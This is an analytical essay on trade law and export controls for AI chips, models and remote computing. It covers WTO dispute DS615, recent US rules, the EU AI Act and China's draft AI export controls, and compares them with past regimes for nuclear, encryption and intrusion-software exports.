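China opened WTO case DS615 by requesting consultations on 12 December 2022, two months after the first general chip rule. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under GATT, GATS and the WTO's agreements on investment and intellectual property. China mainly argues that the controls restrict exports and treat it worse than other WTO members.

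China also claims that the United States told certain companies about new licence requirements before publishing them, contrary to a GATT transparency rule. The letter Nvidia received in August 2022, weeks before the general rules, fits this description. Another claim concerns limits on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

On security, China argues that the United States uses export controls, including controls on items for civilian use, to preserve its technological lead. By China's count, the American list covered about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements. The United States agreed to consultations but replied that national security issues are "political matters" that the WTO can't review or resolve. It let Taiwan join the consultations because of Taiwan's large chip industry, but refused Russia.

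China could have requested a panel after 60 days, but it has instead added to its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. Jaffe confirms that no panel has heard the case, and USTR lists it as pending. China may want to keep the complaint open without risking a ruling that approves the controls. It also has an interest in a broad security exception, because it restricts exports of its own minerals.

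Jaffe calls the legality of the controls a "surprisingly close call". He thinks the texts of Articles I and XI seem to forbid them, but that there is too little case law to be sure. On the security exception, he expects the United States to struggle with limb (iii), because panels have twice found no emergency in American cases. The United States has a stronger argument under limb (ii). China's armed forces have reportedly obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, so the United States could argue that it is restricting trade that indirectly supplies a military.

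Other scholars see less difficulty. In a leading casebook that Jaffe discusses, John Jackson, William Davey and Alan Sykes write that the exception "allows export controls for national security reasons". Kentaro Ikeda, who studied limb (ii) in 2021, would require more from the government when it restricts ordinary commercial chips. As Jaffe summarises it, a panel would ask how likely the item was to reach a military establishment, how sensitive it was and whether there was military tension.

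Jaffe seems too cautious about whether the controls breach Article XI, since it names export licences and panels have applied it to discretionary ones. His doubt about the defence is better founded. The casebook's view fits controls on missile parts, but most AI chips go to companies that use them for advertising, software and research. Whether a panel would excuse controls on those sales would depend on how broadly it read the word "indirectly".

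### The November 2026 chip rule

The rule has two licence requirements, one for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, and one for chips in data centres with large Chinese customers. Chips are goods, so GATT applies even though the government is concerned about the service that the data centre will sell. Officials can refuse the licences, so both requirements probably breach Article XI. The requirement for the five countries also looks like discrimination under Article I, because a buyer in Malaysia needs a licence and a buyer in Japan doesn't.

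The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the rule as a way to enforce existing restrictions. Article XX has an exception for enforcing other laws, but only if those laws comply with GATT. The existing restrictions are the controls on China, whose legality is disputed in DS615. The United States would therefore end up relying on the security exception.

Limb (ii) fits the rule on Chinese customers fairly well. A panel could accept that renting out thousands of chips might indirectly supply China's armed forces, since Chinese policy encourages the military to use civilian technology. The exemption for systems that recommend products and posts also helps, because it suggests officials tried to spare harmless uses.

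China would reply that the controls also have an economic aim. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for AI with "military and civilian purposes". The administration has treated some controls as negotiable. It allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in China in return for a 25% payment. According to Jaffe, it also suspended for a year a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. This bargaining makes it harder to argue that each control is essential, though a government can bargain over security in good faith.

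The licence requirement for the five countries is more vulnerable to challenge. When a Malaysian bank buys 100 chips to detect fraud, nobody in the deal intends to supply an army. The government would have to argue that smuggling through Malaysia is common enough to justify checking every buyer. It would also have to explain why American companies are exempt when they use the same chips in the same city. It could plausibly answer that BIS can punish a company in the United States more easily than one in Malaysia, but a panel might still see the exemption as an advantage for American cloud companies.

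Limb (iii) is a weak alternative. The United States and China are military rivals, but they still trade on a large scale and negotiate over these controls, so it is hard to say that their relations have nearly broken down. The United States has no comparable dispute with Singapore or Brazil, although it could argue that an emergency with China justifies controls on other countries too.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

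When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a hospital in Paris lost access to a model that ran on Anthropic's servers, which in WTO terms is a service. *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, records the order as an export-related measure and rates it "certainly harmful" to foreign interests. That rating describes the order's economic effect and doesn't mean the order broke a treaty.

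GATS doesn't generally forbid a state from restricting its own companies' exports of services, so the hospital's government would have little basis for a complaint. The order also didn't discriminate between foreign countries, since it covered all of them.

A complainant could try to bring the case under GATT by using the American government's own theory. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order treated access as a "release" of the model, as if Anthropic had handed over the technology. The government might defend this by pointing to the risk of distillation, since rivals can train their own models on the model's answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because BIS has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Even if the argument succeeded in an American court, a WTO panel would be unlikely to treat a chatbot's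 reply as a good, and GATT covers only goods.

The strongest claim under GATS would concern foreign companies that use the models to serve American customers. Suppose a French security firm checks software for American customers and relies on Mythos 5 to find flaws. The United States has promised in GATS to treat foreign suppliers of computer services no worse than its own, but the order let American firms keep an important tool while denying it to their French competitor. In practice everyone lost the models at first, but a group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back before others did, so the French firm would still have gone without it.

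The United States would then need the GATS security exception, which closely follows GATT's, but the order would struggle to meet it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Such a broad restriction might be plausible as a precaution if officials couldn't tell who was using the models. But cutting off a Paris hospital has no obvious connection with supplying a military, and a flaw in a model's safeguards isn't an emergency in relations between states.

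No government is likely to bring this case now, since the order lasted only 18 days and the WTO doesn't award damages for past losses. Companies can't bring WTO cases themselves. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in a US court instead.

### The EU AI Act

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules about what characteristics products must have or how companies make them. It clearly applies when the AI Act regulates a medical device or a machine that contains AI. The EU notified the draft Act to the WTO under this agreement in 2021, so it seems to accept that the agreement applies to at least part of the Act.

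The TBT Agreement covers only goods, but most frontier models reach customers as services, so GATS would apply to them. GATS requires the EU to administer its rules reasonably and impartially in the service sectors it has opened, which include computer services. It also restrains technical standards that are more burdensome than necessary, but its general rules on this are less developed than the TBT Agreement's.

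If a panel did apply the TBT Agreement to frontier models, the main test would be Article 2.2, which bars rules that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. The complainant has to suggest a less restrictive alternative that is reasonably available and would contribute as much to the objective. The panel must also consider how serious the consequences would be if the rule failed.

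The United States could propose California's SB 53 as the alternative, because it also aims to prevent catastrophes but costs companies less and doesn't let officials withdraw a model. The EU would answer that the two laws don't offer the same protection, because SB 53 lets a developer comply by publishing a weak safety plan and following it.

The EU would probably win this argument. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, the complainants proposed higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buyers. They lost because they hadn't shown that these would reduce smoking as much. The United States would have similar trouble proving that disclosure prevents as many accidents as supervision, since neither law has been in force long enough to provide much evidence.

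Two narrower duties are easier to challenge. The first requires only foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, so the United States could claim discrimination under Article 2.1. The EU could reply that its authorities can already reach European companies, and that the duty puts foreign ones in the same position. The second is the copyright duty, if it covers training abroad. The United States could argue that this duty does little for European authors, who still couldn't sue at home over copying in Texas. But a panel might accept the EU's aim of fair competition as legitimate.

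A complainant could also argue that the Act discriminates in practice, because most models in the top tier are American. That alone wouldn't be enough, because the tier depends on computation, which is at least roughly related to a model's risk.

### What a successful complaint can achieve

If Malaysia challenged the chip rule and won, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the ruling wouldn't bind anyone until that body decided the appeal. The body hasn't been able to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments until too few judges remained. The appeal would therefore never end, and Malaysia would never get permission to retaliate.

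National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out in December 2022 that the United States could defeat China's complaint in this way. It confused the Appellate Body, however, with the Dispute Settlement Body, the meeting of members that adopts rulings. In January 2023 the United States appealed against its losses on steel, aluminium and Hong Kong, and those rulings have had no legal force since.

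Even when the Appellate Body worked, winning a case often achieved little. A country that ignores a final ruling faces only retaliation, usually higher tariffs, which a small country can seldom afford to impose on a large one. Antigua won its gambling case, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, but the United States kept its restrictions. The United States also lost a case about duties on Japanese steel in 2001, and USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) includes another report on U.S. compliance with that ruling, numbered as the 269th addendum.

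Countries with restricted access to American chips can contest their treatment in an international forum, as China's complaint shows, but none of them can force the United States to accept the result. Many also depend on American chips and may not want to provoke the government that licenses them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that these countries have no such forum, which is not strictly true.

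Governments also retaliate outside the WTO. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to its new chip controls. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the Commission to impose countermeasures when another country blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges.

The legal test can still help governments write better rules. A licence requirement limited to likely military customers is easier to defend than one that covers a whole country, and it does less damage to trade. Officials who must explain why a control is necessary may notice that part of it serves only to protect an industry. Governments that object to a rule can use the same arguments in negotiations or in the WTO's committees, where members question each other's measures without suing.

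The test also has full legal force between some members. The EU, China, Brazil and others have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators while the Appellate Body can't hear them, but the United States hasn't joined them. If China challenged the AI Act, it could get a binding decision. It could probably get one on the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines too, but it couldn't get one on the American controls.

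## AI export controls compared with controls on other dual-use technologies

An export control does little good if buyers can get the same item from another country. Since the early Cold War, supplier governments have therefore agreed on common lists of what to control. The American controls on AI chips and models aren't part of any such agreement, and neither are the controls that China proposed in October 2026. Experience with older technologies suggests six questions to ask about them:

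- Have governments agreed on a list of controlled items?
- Do the other suppliers apply it?
- Can an exporter measure whether an item is above the threshold, and do officials revise the threshold?
- Can anyone check how the buyer uses the item?
- Does the control spare basic research?
- Can the buyer get the item, or a good substitute, elsewhere?

### The three main supplier groups

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year, and their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after Iraq used imported chemicals to make weapons for its war with Iran. Its members, 42 countries and the EU, control exports of ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.

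The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and most other dual-use goods, including computers. It replaced COCOM, which Western allies had used to restrict sales to communist countries. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their restrictions in force until they agreed on one in December 1995. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

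None of the three groups is based on a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, apply them through their own laws and make their own licensing decisions.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other suppliers apply it | Most, including Russia and China | Most, but Russia and China aren't members | Most, but China isn't a member |
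| Measurable threshold | Often, such as frequency changers that reach 600 Hz, which can drive centrifuges | Often, such as fermenters of 20 litres or more | Usually |
| End-use checks | International inspectors for nuclear material | International inspectors for chemicals, none for biology | Only by individual governments |
| Basic research spared | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Available elsewhere | Rarely | Often | Depends on the item |

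Nuclear controls do best on these questions because uranium and plutonium pass through few facilities and inspectors can weigh them. Even so, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Chemicals are harder to control because many have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink.

### Wassenaar since 2022

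Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its control list, and Russia has done so repeatedly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Völkerrechtsblog says Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies such as advanced semiconductors. Members still updated the list in 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the changes across the supplier groups as incremental and notes that the Russian veto stopped several additions.

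Governments that wanted the blocked controls have adopted them on their own, including Spain and the Netherlands in 2023. In September 2024 the United States let exporters send some of the items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy its rules. The EU updated its common list on 8 September 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies*, which relays a Financial Times report, calls this the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. The Commission argued that uniform EU controls would be more effective and fairer to companies. Part of the update still came from the international groups, according to Akin Gump's *EU updates dual-use export control list*.

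A growing number of countries apply similar controls without a single agreed text. This is better than nothing for chipmaking equipment, but exporters have to compare national lists to see where they differ. The American performance thresholds for AI chips aren't on any multilateral list.

### Fast computers and rising thresholds

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of fast computers, which can simulate nuclear explosions and help break codes. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, the rules of January 1996 required a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones. The government then raised the civilian threshold five times.

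| Date of the rule or announcement | Licence threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The speed threshold for computer export controls rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as officials tried to keep up with ordinary hardware. In 1999 Apple launched a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Buyers could also connect many slower computers to do the work of a controlled one.

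In a 1995 study, Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University explained the problem with controlling computer exports by speed. A useful threshold has to be above the speed of computers too common to control and below the speed that important military work requires. Once common computers are fast enough for that work, no threshold can be useful.

Congress made computer export controls harder to update. After American computers turned up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it passed a law in 1997 that required officials to inspect every machine above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) after delivery to a third-tier country. The law also required the president to wait 180 days before a change to that threshold could take effect. Within a few years the inspection rule covered ordinary office servers, and China allowed few inspections. Congress later cut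 the wait to 60 days.

Today's chip thresholds cover a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800 for the most restricted group of chips. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

Yet the US government has left the thresholds unchanged since 2023, and it has a better reason to do so than it had in the 1990s. The old controls were meant to stop other countries from running particular military calculations, so they served no purpose once common computers could run them. The AI controls are meant to preserve a lead over China, and a fixed threshold leaves Chinese buyers further behind as American companies move to faster chips. It also restricts more products each year, including some that are no longer at the frontier. The January 2026 decision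 to review sales of chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case eased some of these restrictions without changing the thresholds.

### Encryption

US law treated strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, and companies could usually export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 computers. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers up to about 26 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, so the keys that companies could easily export no longer protected their customers.

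The controls were also inconsistent. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, published its source code as a book in 1995. Americans could legally send the book abroad, where volunteers scanned it, but needed a licence to send the same code on a disk.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. In May 1999 an appeals panel held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but by then the government had announced that it would relax the rules. American companies had also complained that they were losing sales. A 1999 study at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

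Since January 2000, companies have been able to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries, though at first they needed a single technical review. People could put open source code online if they emailed the US government its location. Encryption is still on the Wassenaar list, with broad exemptions.

The old export limits on encryption did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using weak "export-grade" keys because programmers had never removed support for them from the websites' software.

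Model weights, like encryption software, are files that anyone can copy once a developer has published them. A company could cite the Bernstein case to challenge a ban on publishing weights, but a court might not treat weights as speech, because they are long lists of numbers that people can't read as they read source code. However, a few good programmers in any country could write a strong encryption program, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. The encryption precedent is therefore a strong argument against controlling models that competitors can already match, but a weaker one against controlling the newest closed models.

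### Intrusion software

In the early 2010s researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade or defeat a computer's defences and then take data or run outside commands. The entry covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

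Security researchers need the same technology. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American company's product and writes a program to demonstrate it. The company needs to know how the program works to repair the flaw, but explaining it could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed the US version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most critical. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

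The United States went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The US version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The exemption mattered because attackers and defenders use the same methods. AI models that find software flaws, such as Mythos 5, are also useful to both, and the June 2026 order took Mythos 5 away from cybersecurity firms too.

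### The six questions applied to AI

| | AI chips | Remote computing access | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list | No, only American thresholds | No, only the American rule of November 2026 | No |
| Other suppliers apply it | Mostly, because makers outside China depend on American technology | Only data centres with chips under US jurisdiction | No |
| Measurable threshold | Yes, unchanged since 2023 | Yes, if the operator knows who its customers are | Training computation is measurable but a poor guide to danger |
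| End-use checks | Possible but patchy, because buyers resell chips | Partly, since operators can watch accounts and usage | Yes for a hosted model, no for downloaded weights |
| Basic research spared | Results are, but the chips aren't | Small projects are, because of the volume limit | Published weights are, but closed weights may not be |
| Available elsewhere | Huawei's chips, in limited numbers | Chinese data centres, with less capacity | Yes, except for the newest closed models |

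Chips are the easiest to control by these criteria because they are physical and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Large-scale use of chips is also hard to hide. Ten thousand chips could train a model with 10^26 operations in about four months. They would fill 1,250 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, which would weigh about 160 tonnes and draw up to 13 megawatts, as much as a small town.

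A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

Chips are much harder to track than uranium. Companies sell millions of them, mostly for harmless purposes, and no international body counts them. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 US bill, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. This would help find smuggled chips but would not show what legitimate buyers use them for.

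Remote computing is in one respect easier to control than exported chips, because the provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer at any time. Identifying the customer is harder than cutting off access, since a Chinese company can rent through a foreign firm.

The developer of a closed model can control its use in practice, because the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what users ask and block them. But export law is a poor basis for this control, because BIS has long held that using software remotely isn't an export. No one can control an open model once someone has downloaded it.

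Open models are also the easiest for foreign buyers to replace. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and that users have made over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. An American ban on publishing weights would leave all of these available. A control on the newest closed models would work only until a competitor published a comparable model.

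### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported.

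China's draft export rules would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026)). They would require a licence for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, are above that size. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category, would also need a licence, whatever their size (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)).

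DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the draft will give Chinese companies more clearly defined restrictions. The draft's parameter threshold is easy to measure, but training computation is a better guide to a model's power. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose one model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, and another has 500 billion and uses them all. The second takes ten times as much computation to train on 30 trillion tokens (9×10^25 operations against 9×10^24), but only the first crosses China's parameter threshold. The draft's test of world-leading capabilities might cover the second, but a company can't calculate in advance whether it will.

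China's draft controls don't fully exempt open-source releases, although summaries of the draft can give that impression. Only technology that is already public is exempt. New open-source releases of AI technology would need an automatic licence, which officials should grant almost as soon as a company files, according to the ministry's explanation reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). This resembles the American rule of 2000 on emailing the location of open encryption code. The Chinese government would also learn of each such release and could later make approval less automatic.

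The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. This answers questions that American law leaves open.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | China's draft, for restricted technology | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model | Normally not an export, although the June 2026 order treated it as one |
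| As closed weights on the customer's own servers | Needs a licence | No separate entry on the control list, but some users and uses need a licence |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence | Outside the rules |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

China would therefore control the transfer of weights more strictly than the United States does, but it wouldn't treat access through an API as an export. The draft is also milder than the limits on foreign access to the most advanced models that, according to Reuters, Chinese officials discussed with companies in July. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. The draft fits that description because it keeps open releases legal but gives officials a record of them.

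So far the new procedure hasn't stopped the best-known laboratories. ChinaTechNews quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights.

The draft's cybersecurity entries could repeat the mistake of 2013. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Defenders use both technologies, and they use the malicious code to test their own systems. The ministry promised easier licences for several activities, including joint research abroad and work on international standards, but it didn't list the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

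### Acting without a multilateral regime

To control AI chips through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the United States would have needed the consent of Russia, whose army wants Western electronics. Such broad agreement is less necessary for chips because a few governments can control most of the supply chain. Older regimes also started small. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven countries, and others joined once its rules existed. On this view, the United States should act first and then bring in the countries that matter most, as it did with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking machines.

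Critics reply that key countries often join late or only in part. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines in October 2022, but the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect only in the second half of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Some of that increase came from older orders, but Chinese factories also had a strong reason to buy while they could. In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi wrote in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States still needed to rally its partners.

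A government acting alone can also mix security with commerce, because nobody is there to stop it. A multilateral regime would be unlikely to have approved a chip sale to China in return for a 25% payment to the US Treasury. Völkerrechtsblog adds that the countries facing restrictions have no part in setting the criteria. It describes the change from COCOM to Wassenaar, which brought in more countries and published its lists, as an imperfect improvement. Although including the countries a regime is meant to restrict is fairer to them, they can then block controls much more easily, as Russia can with the veto it gained under Wassenaar.

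The case for acting first on chips is convincing as long as Chinese factories can't meet Chinese demand. The United States could use that time to agree with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands on a published, regularly reviewed control list, which wouldn't need Russia's consent. The case is much weaker for models, because China is a leading supplier and its laboratories give most of their models away. An effective control on dangerous models would need Chinese cooperation. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but they haven't agreed on a list of models to control.
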